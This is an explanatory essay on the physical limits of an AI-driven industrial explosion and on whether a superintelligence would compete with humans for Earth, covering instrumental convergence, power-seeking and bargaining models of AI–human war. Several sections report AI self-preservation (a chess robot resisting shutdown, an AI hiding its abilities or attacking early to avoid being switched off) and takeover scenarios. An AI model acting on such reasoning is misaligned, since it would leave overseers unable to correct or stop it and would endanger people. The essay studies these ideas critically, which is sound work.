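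In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates the speed of such an explosion from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. The tables show, for example, how much steel and electricity go into a machine tool, and how much machinery goes into making the steel. Binder assumes that robots and chips have replaced all workers and that the economy uses everything it makes to expand. He calculates that the economy would then double in about a year, which means that equipment and buildings worth $100 billion would produce another $100 billion worth in that time, after replacing what wears out.

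Today's economy cannot grow like this because there would be nobody to work in the extra factories. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce. The cost of robots hardly affects the result. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces $30-an-hour labour pays for itself in six weeks.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* also accounts for better production methods, such as using cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and making each product with the best technique from any year since 1947. The table compares the estimates.

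| Assumptions | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Methods of 2017, all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| The same methods, without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| The same methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Better production methods | 4 to 8 months |

These speeds apply to an economy that already consists mainly of machines making machines. Building that economy would take several years. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

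Ores are a smaller problem. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that after several doublings, miners of copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment for the same output. But mining is such a small part of the economy that this would slow growth by only about a fortieth. Oil is more of a constraint, because building an economy four times as large by present methods would use up most of the remaining oil.

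A commenter on Part 1 doubts that anyone could double the production of the most advanced chips every year. The reply is that chips are a small share of the equipment, so higher spending could make up for long waiting times, though the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The doubt is reasonable, because even a cheap input can be impossible to replace. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Binder also assumes the hardest step, an AI that can do all the work people do.

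*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software, hardware and the wider economy together. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Suppose each 1 per cent improvement in technology makes the next one require 2 per cent more research effort. If automation then supplies 1.3 per cent more effort and higher output pays for another 0.9 per cent, growth accelerates, although neither loop would be strong enough alone.

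In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is still too weak, which is consistent with this result because AI has not yet fully automated software research. The end of the six years, like 13 November 2026, is only the date when an equation reaches infinity.

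### The heat of a growing economy

Energy is the easiest physical limit to calculate. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. About 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth, which reflects 30 per cent and absorbs the rest, 1.2 × 10^17 watts. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts.

On Earth, heat becomes a problem before energy runs short. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so a chip that draws a kilowatt warms its surroundings as much as a one-kilowatt heater. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it has to become warmer. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a formula for the warming, which simplifies to:

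ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/P)^(1/4) − 1]

T is the Earth's average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C), Q is the waste heat and P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Q/P is now about 0.00017, which gives about a hundredth of a degree of warming, negligible compared with the warming from greenhouse gases. If waste heat reached 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, the warming would be 0.7°C. The table applies the formula to larger amounts.

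| Stage | Power (watts) | Doublings from today | Years at 2 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 0.7°C | 1.2 × 10^15 | 6 | 210 |
| By 6°C | 1.0 × 10^16 | 9 | 320 |
| By 12°C | 2.2 × 10^16 | 10 | 350 |
| By 42°C | 8.8 × 10^16 | 12 | 420 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 13 | 460 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 44 | 1,540 |

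Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of 6°C might collapse biodiversity worldwide, and that 12°C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans. With about 42°C of warming, the planet could start to lose its water. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) estimates that warming would reach 12°C in 2370 if energy use grows by 2 per cent a year. If energy use doubled every year, as output does in Binder's automated economy, warming would reach 12°C in only ten years.

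The formula applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the Earth's surface, such as fusion, fossil fuels or sunlight beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground could add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supplied. But real panels turn only about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so they could add as much heat per useful watt as fusion, or more. Even perfect panels would warm the Earth by about 27°C if they covered all of it.

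People could also offset waste heat by reflecting more sunlight. To cancel heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, they would have to reflect that 1 per cent. After seven more doublings, the heat would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so even reflecting all of it would not be enough.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, show that even a huge fuel supply would not sustain exponential growth for long. By their figures, the deuterium in the oceans, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, would last about 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, roughly the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity demand, the deuterium would last about 150 years, but waste heat would raise the Earth to the boiling point of water after 67 years.

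Sixty-seven years is too short as a forecast, because the calculation applies the data centres' growth rate to all human energy use from the start. Data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. At 15 per cent growth, demand from all data centres would take at least 28 years to equal today's total energy use. That delay is small compared with 25 billion years, and this difference in scale is the calculation's main point about exponential growth.

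An AI that did not care about living things could let the Earth get much hotter, but it would not gain many doublings of energy use. With its whole surface at 1,000 kelvin (about 730°C), the Earth would radiate about 3 × 10^19 watts. That is 20 doublings above today's energy use and 24 below the Sun's whole output, so most of the possible growth in energy use has to happen somewhere else.

Companies already plan to put computing in space. SpaceX applied in 2026 for approval to launch a constellation of AI data centres. (Smith works for Blue Origin, another rocket company.) These data centres would have to radiate their heat away, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it off. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about a square kilometre of radiator at room temperature, emitting from both sides. But space has far more room for radiators than the Earth does.

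### How much computation a joule can buy

Intelligence could still grow on a fixed energy supply, because chips can become more efficient. But erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat, so one joule allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. This is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume ten bit erasures for each basic calculation, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule at the Landauer limit. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so efficiency could rise about three million-fold, but only about 200-fold with current kinds of chip. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle exceed the Landauer limit, but nobody knows whether large ones would be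 practical.

The limit is also lower at lower temperatures. A computer at half the temperature needs half as much energy for each erasure, but each square metre of its radiator gives off a sixteenth as much heat. It therefore needs eight times the radiator area to do the same amount of computation.

Even today's chips could perform about 10^28 calculations a second without overheating the Earth. They would use 1.2 × 10^15 watts, enough to warm it by 0.7°C. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* cites an estimate that 10^15 calculations a second are enough to match a human brain, although the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. By the central estimate, these chips could match 12 trillion brains, or about 1,400 for every person alive. At the Landauer limit, the number would be about three million times larger.

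Heat would therefore not prevent a superintelligence from emerging on Earth, unless one needed vastly more computation than this. The more immediate obstacles are building the chips and power stations and finding good enough software.

### Dismantling Mercury

To use much more sunlight than reaches the Earth, an economy would have to collect it in space. A Dyson swarm is a very large set of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute calculated how long it would take to build one from Mercury, which is close to the Sun, rich in minerals and small enough that material is easy to launch from it.

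Armstrong and Sandberg's design uses half of Mercury's mass to make mirrors that weigh about 4 kilograms per square metre. Together the mirrors have the area of a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit. They focus sunlight on power stations, which turn about a third of it into useful energy. Each batch of collectors powers the mining and launching of the next. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed five years to mine each batch of material, turn it into collectors and place them in orbit. On these assumptions the project takes 31 years, and most of the mass moves in the last four.

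The plan has ample energy. Sunlight is so strong at Mercury that each kilogram of mirrors supplies enough energy to launch another kilogram in about four hours, or about 12,000 kilograms in five years. The most doubtful step is making mines and factories multiply at anything like that rate. Binder's automated economy, doubling every year, would grow only 32-fold in five years. Nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself, even on Earth. People now extract about 100 billion tonnes of material a year, and half of Mercury's mass is more than a billion times that.

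Heat could also slow the last stage. Launching material from Mercury takes about 10 million joules a kilogram. If 1 per cent of this energy leaked into the ground, and most of the launches happened within four years, the surface would have to reach about 2,000°C to radiate the heat away, which would melt the rock. If the launches took 400 years instead, the ground would stay below 500°C.

Thinner mirrors would avoid much of this trouble. At a thousandth of a millimetre thick, they would need less than 1 per cent of the material, although they would need struts to hold their shape. The swarm breaks no law of physics, but 31 years looks more like the shortest possible time than a likely one. The swarm would also block nearly all of the Earth's sunlight unless its builders left a gap.

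At Binder's pace of one doubling a year, energy use would reach the Sun's total output in 44 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation agrees with this but offers only rough support, because both calculations assume that machines can already do all the work and that nothing delays them.

### Inward and outward growth

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter distinguished an outward explosion, in which machines turn more and more of the surrounding matter into computers, from an inward one, in which they get more computation out of the matter they already have. Hutter pointed out that minds inside an ever faster computer might not notice the acceleration, because their thoughts and their virtual surroundings would speed up together, while the outside world would seem to them to slow down.

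Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's estimates show how much room each direction offers, measured in effective compute:

| Source of growth | Direction | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Inward | 10^13 |
| More efficient chips | Inward | 10^6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | Outward | 10^5 |
| More chips, using the rest of the Sun's output | Outward | 10^9 |

The total is a factor of 10^33, or about 110 doublings. More than half of these need no extra energy. But the software figure is very uncertain, because it is the middle of a range from 10^9 to 10^17 and depends on a comparison with how efficiently people learn.

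The 10^5-fold increase in the number of chips on Earth comes from giving AI chips a hundred times their present share of electricity and capturing 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. But by Balbi and Lingam's formula, capturing that much energy would warm the Earth by about 10°C even with perfect solar panels, and by about 30°C with fusion. To keep the warming to 0.7°C, an economy that relied on fusion would have to stop at about 60 times today's energy use, which would still allow a 6,000-fold increase in the number of chips.

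Outward growth also slows beyond the solar system. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that a civilisation needs ever more stars to keep its energy use growing exponentially, but cannot reach them faster than light. The number of stars it can use grows with the cube of its radius. If energy use grows at a rate r, the radius must therefore grow at r/3, and the edge reaches the speed of light at a radius of 3c/r. That radius is 300 light-years for growth of 1 per cent a year, and 4.3 light-years, about the distance to the nearest star, for an economy that doubles every year. After that, even if the civilisation expanded at the speed of light, its energy use could grow only about eightfold each time its radius doubled.

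## Why a superintelligence might compete with humans for Earth

Most of the energy and matter that a growing machine economy could use lies beyond the Earth. The fear that a superintelligence would take the Earth as well rests on four premises:

1. The AI has goals that more resources always serve better.
2. It does not value humans.
3. The Earth's matter, energy or sunlight is useful to it.
4. It can take these more cheaply than it can trade for them or leave them alone.

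If all four are true, the AI takes whatever it can use, and people lose the things that keep them alive. It could do this without hating anyone, because people are, as Yudkowsky wrote, "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

### From a chess robot to the whole Earth

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AIs of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more games. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps an AI pursue almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot might rob banks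 to pay for chess tutors, and that it should acquire resources early, to use them for longer and keep others from using them.

The instrumental convergence thesis, named by Bostrom (2012) in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying alive and gaining resources. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Together they imply that a highly intelligent AI could care nothing for people and still want the resources people have.

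Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of how an AI might compete with humans for resources. The universe consists of separate regions, and the AI acts in each of them to reach the final state it values most. Suppose it is indifferent to the region where humans live, but could build solar panels there that produce more energy than they take to build, leaving a surplus for use elsewhere. Building them can't make its final result worse, and makes it better whenever the best plan for the other regions needs the extra energy. In this model, the AI trades with humans only while it gains more from trade than it would from force. It leaves them alone only if its goals give some value to the state of their region, and even then they may not be safe. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, one of which is that the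 AI knows exactly what each action will achieve, so taking resources never risks failure.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would freeze the Earth, even if it left the planet itself alone. The AI could also burn living things for energy. By Soares's rough recollection, burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take humans apart than to guard against this.

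The fuel is the weakest of the three reasons, because ten days of sunlight is a trivial gain for an AI that controls a star. The other two depend on how much trouble the AI would take to keep humans alive.

### Whether most goals call for more resources

Some goals give an AI no reason to gather resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or redesign itself would delay the delivery. But a goal with a clear end point can still lead an AI to use enormous resources. In an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the Earth into computers to speed up the search.

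Gallow asks what we could predict about an AI if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, it would be equally likely to prefer either one, so random desires do not favour taking resources over leaving them. Gallow does find three weaker tendencies: the AI leans towards actions with more predictable results, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to further choices. For example, suppose it sees one prize a day for five days and may take only one. It takes the first only if it likes that prize best, so four times out of five it waits.

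An agent can prefer to have further choices without wanting power or even survival. For example, a game of Russian roulette that offers a new choice after every round can lead to more choices than a safe option that ends the game. Still, Gallow's result about single choices weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to, because resources are useful for later actions, which a single choice leaves out.

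Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often merge:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Such agents will pursue power.
- They will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and the first gives it little support. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care a little about the people in those other countries. Both examples rely on concern for others, and a person with no scruples and no fear of arrest would behave differently, so the examples count against the second premise as much as the first.

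Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They showed that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better in positions that leave more outcomes open. Being switched off leaves only one outcome open. If an agent can choose between the "off" state and nine others, and is equally likely to favour any of the ten, it will choose "off" one time in ten.

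Thorstad replies with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If a Dreamland of 91 states replaced the "off" state, then by the same reasoning, the agent would go there 91 times in 100. So either designers can easily make AI harmless, or the number of possible outcomes is a poor guide to what goals a real AI will have. Thorstad leans towards the second conclusion. Designers train an AI towards particular goals, so it does not pick them at random.

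In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. An agent loses nothing by moving to a position where it can do everything it could do before and more. But real positions often differ in the kind of power they offer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, leaving each of the others at one in six. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates the fourth should take the first position, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes, whereas the second gives it a five in six chance. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is one in two instead of one in three.

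This difficulty disappears when power is nearly absolute, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can get whatever it wants. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be most predictive for an AI with a good chance of gaining such power, and much less predictive for one with strong rivals. The first premise is more plausible if a fast takeoff gives one system a decisive strategic advantage.

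Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each of them would accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the order. A contest begins when they want different toppings and nobody will give way.

### Why modest aims might not last

Yudkowsky gave several reasons in 2024 to doubt that a superintelligence would limit itself to few resources. If an AI escaped from OpenAI and ran quietly in the woods on a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Companies hope to sell AI that can cure cancer or ageing, and an easygoing system is unlikely to do either. He also compared a superintelligence with the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn although it has no feelings about pawns. A version that let its opponent keep one or two pawns would not be simpler to build.

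He also thinks modest aims are unstable. An AI that wanted only a good enough result could get it by building a successor that wanted the best possible one, much as a lazy person might build hard-working servants. And if training left an AI with a hundred different wants, the AI would enclose the Sun if even one of them always benefited from a little more energy.

An AI could develop unlimited aims in these ways, but Yudkowsky does not show that it must. An AI can work tirelessly on a problem and stop when it has solved it. One that is satisfied with a good enough result may build a dangerous successor, but it could equally choose one of many less drastic methods. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its present goals. Yudkowsky's argument about the number of AIs is stronger. If dozens of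 companies build such systems, one with unlimited aims may be enough to bring AI into competition with humans for Earth, unless the others can stop it.

As *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) points out, the philosophical criticism does not remove the concern, but it changes the evidence needed to support it. People now have to find out what trained systems actually pursue.

### The price of sunlight

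Some enthusiasts for fast AI progress argue that even an AI that always wants more would not need the Earth, because the Solar System is so large. The physicist Frank Tipler made a similar argument in 2015.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that an AI that cared nothing for humans would have no reason to leave the Earth even its sunlight. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the sky, so the owner of a Dyson swarm would give up that share of its energy by leaving a hole for the Earth's light. The same share of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault can easily afford to send you $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to. Similarly, an AI that left the hole would have slightly less energy for everything it did care about and would get nothing in return.

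An AI that cared about humans could support them with very little of the Solar System's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all human bodies together need roughly 800 billion watts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The comparison with Arnault is imperfect. He has given large sums to charity, and giving $77 to everyone alive would cost more than three times his fortune, whereas the AI would need to spare only one Earth. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen for his own reasons. Yudkowsky is arguing only against the idea that an AI with no concern for humans would spare them because space is big, and his argument succeeds against it. It leaves open whether the AI would lack that concern.

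The amount of sunlight the builders would give up to keep the Earth lit also depends on how the swarm works. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit would circle the Sun faster than the Earth does, so the hole would have to keep moving through the swarm to stay in line with the Earth. The builders might find it simpler to keep a band around the Sun permanently clear, in the plane of the Earth's orbit. If the band is just wide enough for the Earth, its share of the Sun's light is the Earth's radius (6,400 kilometres) divided by the Earth's distance from the Sun (150 million kilometres), or about 4 × 10^−5. That is nearly 100,000 times the hole's share, but still only 0.004 per cent. Every free orbit around the Sun crosses this plane, so the collectors would have to turn edge-on as they passed through it.

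Both figures treat the Sun as a point. To keep its whole disc visible from the Earth, the open band at Mercury's distance would have to cover about 0.7 per cent of the sky around the Sun. Collectors farther out could still catch most of the light that passed through it and missed the Earth.

The swarm's heat could also make the Earth uninhabitable. If the swarm turned all the light it caught into heat and released it evenly in every direction, the Earth would receive about as much infrared as it now receives sunlight. If it still received its normal daylight too, it would warm by more than 50°C, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. To prevent this, the builders would have to direct the heat elsewhere or shield the Earth from it, which would probably take little energy compared with a whole star's output. But the Earth would stay habitable inside or beside a Dyson swarm only if the builders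 deliberately protected it, so an AI that merely ignored humans would still kill them.

### Trade without a living wage

Perhaps humans could buy their sunlight. Economists have known for two centuries that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one repair. The AI gives up 10 reports for each repair it makes, but the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person 5 reports for each repair, it ends up with 5 more reports than if it had made the repair itself, and the person gets 5 reports for an hour's work instead of one.

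Now suppose the person works ten hours a day and earns 50 reports. The land and energy that grow a day's food could instead produce 80 reports for the AI, so a day's food costs 80 reports. The person starves, even though every trade leaves both sides better off. The AI also gains more by taking the land, which brings it 80 reports a day, than by trading, which saves it 50. Comparative advantage shows that a party has something worth selling, but the price may not cover what that party needs to live.

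Yudkowsky and Soares both use horses as an example. When cars replaced them, a horse's work was often no longer worth the price of its hay, and the number of horses fell sharply. Most remaining horses are alive because people like having them around. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and use their atoms to build a better trading partner.

Force also has disadvantages: people resist, and laws or other powerful AIs could make an attack difficult or risky. An AI only somewhat stronger than humanity might therefore prefer to pay for what it wants. The fourth premise becomes more plausible as the gap in power widens.

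### What slight concern could buy

Christiano thinks the dispute is about the second premise. In a comment on Soares's post, he guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a trillionth to a billionth. If the gain is that small, even a very weak preference for keeping humans alive would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on things most of them hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they do not believe in.

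Christiano expects AI preferences to be messy, like human ones, and sees many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. It might also spare humans because other powerful beings, such as aliens, wanted it to. He also gives little weight to the danger of a rival superintelligence, because he thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could ensure that humans almost never caused it serious trouble, using less than a trillionth of its resources.

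Soares replied that his post was only about a completely indifferent AI. He thinks making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right values. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but it might keep improved copies of them instead of the originals. Similarly, people who saved a wilderness might alter it to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own taste.

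Other answers concern the resources needed to keep humans alive. An AI might be willing to spend a little to keep a person alive, but if it was dismantling the Earth, that person would need a sealed habitat with its own air and food, which would take more. An AI that cared slightly about a vast number of things could also run out of resources before it reached humanity. But humans are hardly a random item among those things, since they already exist and they built the AI.

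Slight preferences can also count against us. If almost nothing is at stake economically, an AI would act on even a mild dislike of humans, or a mild wish to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre. On Christiano's argument, an AI could let humans survive while giving up very little, but whether it would do so still depends on what it happens to want.

A little evidence suggests that training on human writing gives AI more than an arbitrary set of aims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that seeks a cure for cancer by giving everyone tumours, because that is the quickest way to run trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives, not to cause harm. The reply shows that the model can recognise the relevant values, but not how a far more powerful system would act when nobody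 could stop it.

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. Another commenter first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people if it took over, then lowered it to about 20 per cent. These estimates are guesses. Soares said he had not thought much about the question because he cared more about who would shape the rest of the universe. A critic answered that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed.

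### Taking the Earth and wrecking it

Christiano thinks an AI is more likely to ruin the climate by industrialising quickly, killing a great many people as a side effect, than to take the Earth for its value. The two claims depend on different premises and stages of growth.

An AI that already works in space would probably use easier material before it used the Earth. The Earth has only about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the planets, and lifting a kilogram away from it takes about seven times as much energy as lifting one from Mercury. By the time the AI wanted the Earth, it would have so many resources that sparing the planet would mean giving up only a tiny share of them, and even slight concern for humans might be enough to make it do so.

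The size of the Solar System would not protect humans at first, because the chip factories, power stations and mines are all on Earth. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat alone could make large parts of the planet uninhabitable within about ten years. Long before that, new factories and solar farms would compete with agriculture for land and water.

At this stage, sparing humans would mainly slow an AI down. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by something like a month. If the AI has no rivals, and the galaxies it could reach slip out of range over roughly ten billion years, a month's delay would lose it only about one part in a hundred billion of what it could reach.

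An AI with a rival would risk more by delaying its growth to spare humans. In an economy that doubles every year, a side that waits a month ends up about 6 per cent smaller than it would have been. If the economy doubles every month, as in Hanson's forecast, that side ends up half the size. An AI that expected to lose everything to a faster competitor might not accept such a delay even if it cared a fair amount about humans. Christiano therefore considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Weaker AIs might also kill many people during the takeover itself, because they would lack gentler ways to control people. Soares expects less of a struggle over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

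An AI could do harm as a side effect even if its aims were limited and it was not completely indifferent to humans. The only goal of Minsky's machine is to find one proof, but it would do enormous damage if it tried to find it as fast as possible with computers built on the Earth.

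## How the framing changes forecasts and policies

The fear that a superintelligence will take the Earth from humans depends on three assumptions. The first is that resources are fixed, so anything humans keep is a loss to the AI. The second is that humans and AI each act as a single side, although humans belong to rival states and companies and there may be many AIs. The third is that each side gains mainly by taking from the other rather than through production or trade. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the forecast can change even if the takeoff is just as fast and the AI just as indifferent to people.

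### When an AI would choose to fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a way to divide them that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight anyway. Two of his answers apply to AI. Each side may bluff about its strength, and either may be unable to make promises the other can rely on.

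A simple model in this tradition illustrates the choice an AI would face. The AI can fight for everything, or leave humans a share and keep the rest. It fights if

p(1 − c) > (1 − s)(1 − q)

Here p is the AI's chance of winning a war with humans, c is the share of all resources that the war would destroy, s is the share the AI would leave to humans under peace, and q is the risk that humans would later build a rival that takes everything from it. An AI that loses the war gets nothing, and one that wins faces no further danger from rivals. When the risks are small, the AI fights if its expected loss from war, (1 − p) + c, is less than its expected loss from peace, s + q.

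In the first three cases in the table, s is 4.5 × 10^−10, the share of sunlight in Yudkowsky's argument. In the fourth, the AI cannot leave the Earth and humans keep a third of it, roughly the share of its land that farmers use now.

| Case | p | c | q | Value of fighting | Value of peace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.99999999955 | Peace |
| Nearly all-powerful AI | 1 | 10^−12 | 0 | 0.999999999999 | 0.99999999955 | Fight |
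| Strong AI that fears a rival | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.989 | 0.95 | Fight |
| Strong AI confined to Earth | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.667 | Fight |

The Earth's sunlight is not nearly worth a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. With no rival to fear, the AI would fight for that light only if its chance of losing plus the share destroyed came to less than about one in 2.2 billion. But a rival risk of just over 1 per cent is enough to make the strong AI fight, for a reason unrelated to sunlight. The fourth case isolates the effect of the one-planet picture. The AI is no stronger or greedier than in the first case, but humans now need a large part of everything it can reach.

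If an AI values every extra unit of resources as much as the last, the total amount multiplies both sides of the formula and cancels out. The size of the Solar System then matters only because it makes the humans' share smaller.

Total resources can matter directly if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose x units are worth x/(x + 1) to the AI, so that one unit gives it half the maximum possible value. With one unit in total, the AI in the fourth case still fights, because fighting is worth 0.49 and peace 0.40. With 1,000 units, peace is worth 0.9985 and fighting 0.989, so it gives up a third of the resources to avoid a small risk. It switches from fighting to peace at about 48 units. With a 5 per cent rival risk, however, it fights even when there are 1,000 units. Not every kind of diminishing value makes the total matter. If value rises with the square root of resources,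 the total cancels out again.

Humans in the first case could also demand more than sunlight. They have a 1 per cent chance of winning everything that survives a war, so they should refuse any offer below about 1 per cent of all resources, and the AI should be willing to give up to 1.1 per cent. In the second case, the AI would concede at most a trillionth of all resources, which is 1/450 of what is needed to light the Earth. In this model, some bargain is always better than war as long as nobody fears a rival, but humans may not be able to live on what it gives them, as was also true of comparative advantage.

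### How takeoff speed changes the odds

In a slow takeoff, AI spends years at a level where it might well lose a fight against humans, and people can use those years to strengthen their defences. In a fast takeoff, AI's chance of winning may go from almost zero to almost one before anyone responds.

The destruction c depends on how much the AI still needs people. After an explosion in software alone, people would still run the chip factories, power stations and mines. If a war would destroy half of what the AI could otherwise use, the AI would prefer peace even if it were certain to win and faced a 40 per cent risk of a rival. Robots that could build and run the factories would bring c down towards zero. An AI that planned ahead might therefore cooperate through the software explosion and become dangerous only during the slower industrial explosion that followed.

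A fast takeoff has two opposite effects on q. It may leave every competitor far behind. But if one company can get from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few months, another can probably do it soon afterwards, so an AI that leaves people alone may face a rival within a year.

Promises are also least reliable when power shifts quickly. Suppose people can safely switch an AI off today but not next year. The AI may promise to leave them the whole Earth, but nothing will make it keep that promise next year, so they have a reason to switch it off now. An AI that expects this has a reason to hide its abilities or attack early. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's theory to argue that bluffing and broken promises would be unusually serious problems between humans and AI, because AI's abilities are hard to measure and may rise abruptly. He proposes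 better measurement and limits on how much capabilities improve.

The model treats all AIs as one side, which makes war look more attractive than it may be. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a second AI would help the humans and cut the first AI's chance of winning to 50 per cent. The first AI's overall chance of winning then drops from 99 to 94 per cent, and it prefers peace despite the 5 per cent rival risk. But the second AI might instead join the attack and share the proceeds.

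### Law, property and contracts

Hanson pictures many AIs in a growing economy under one legal system. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care mostly about whether the locals respect their property. He argued that if the robots rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves, humans could have a long and prosperous future in whatever strange world the robots make.

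On this view, people do not have to work for a living because, unlike horses, they own things. In an economy that doubles every month, as in Hanson's forecast, $1,000 earning the average return would grow to about $4 million in a year. A tiny share of a fast-growing economy could support everyone alive.

The robots would need a reason to keep including humans in the law. If they can tell humans from robots, they could protect one another's property and take ours, as European settlers often did with the people whose land they wanted. Humans are safer if any robot that helps to rob them has to fear being robbed next. That requires several AIs of similar strength, so humans would lose this protection if one AI gained a decisive lead.

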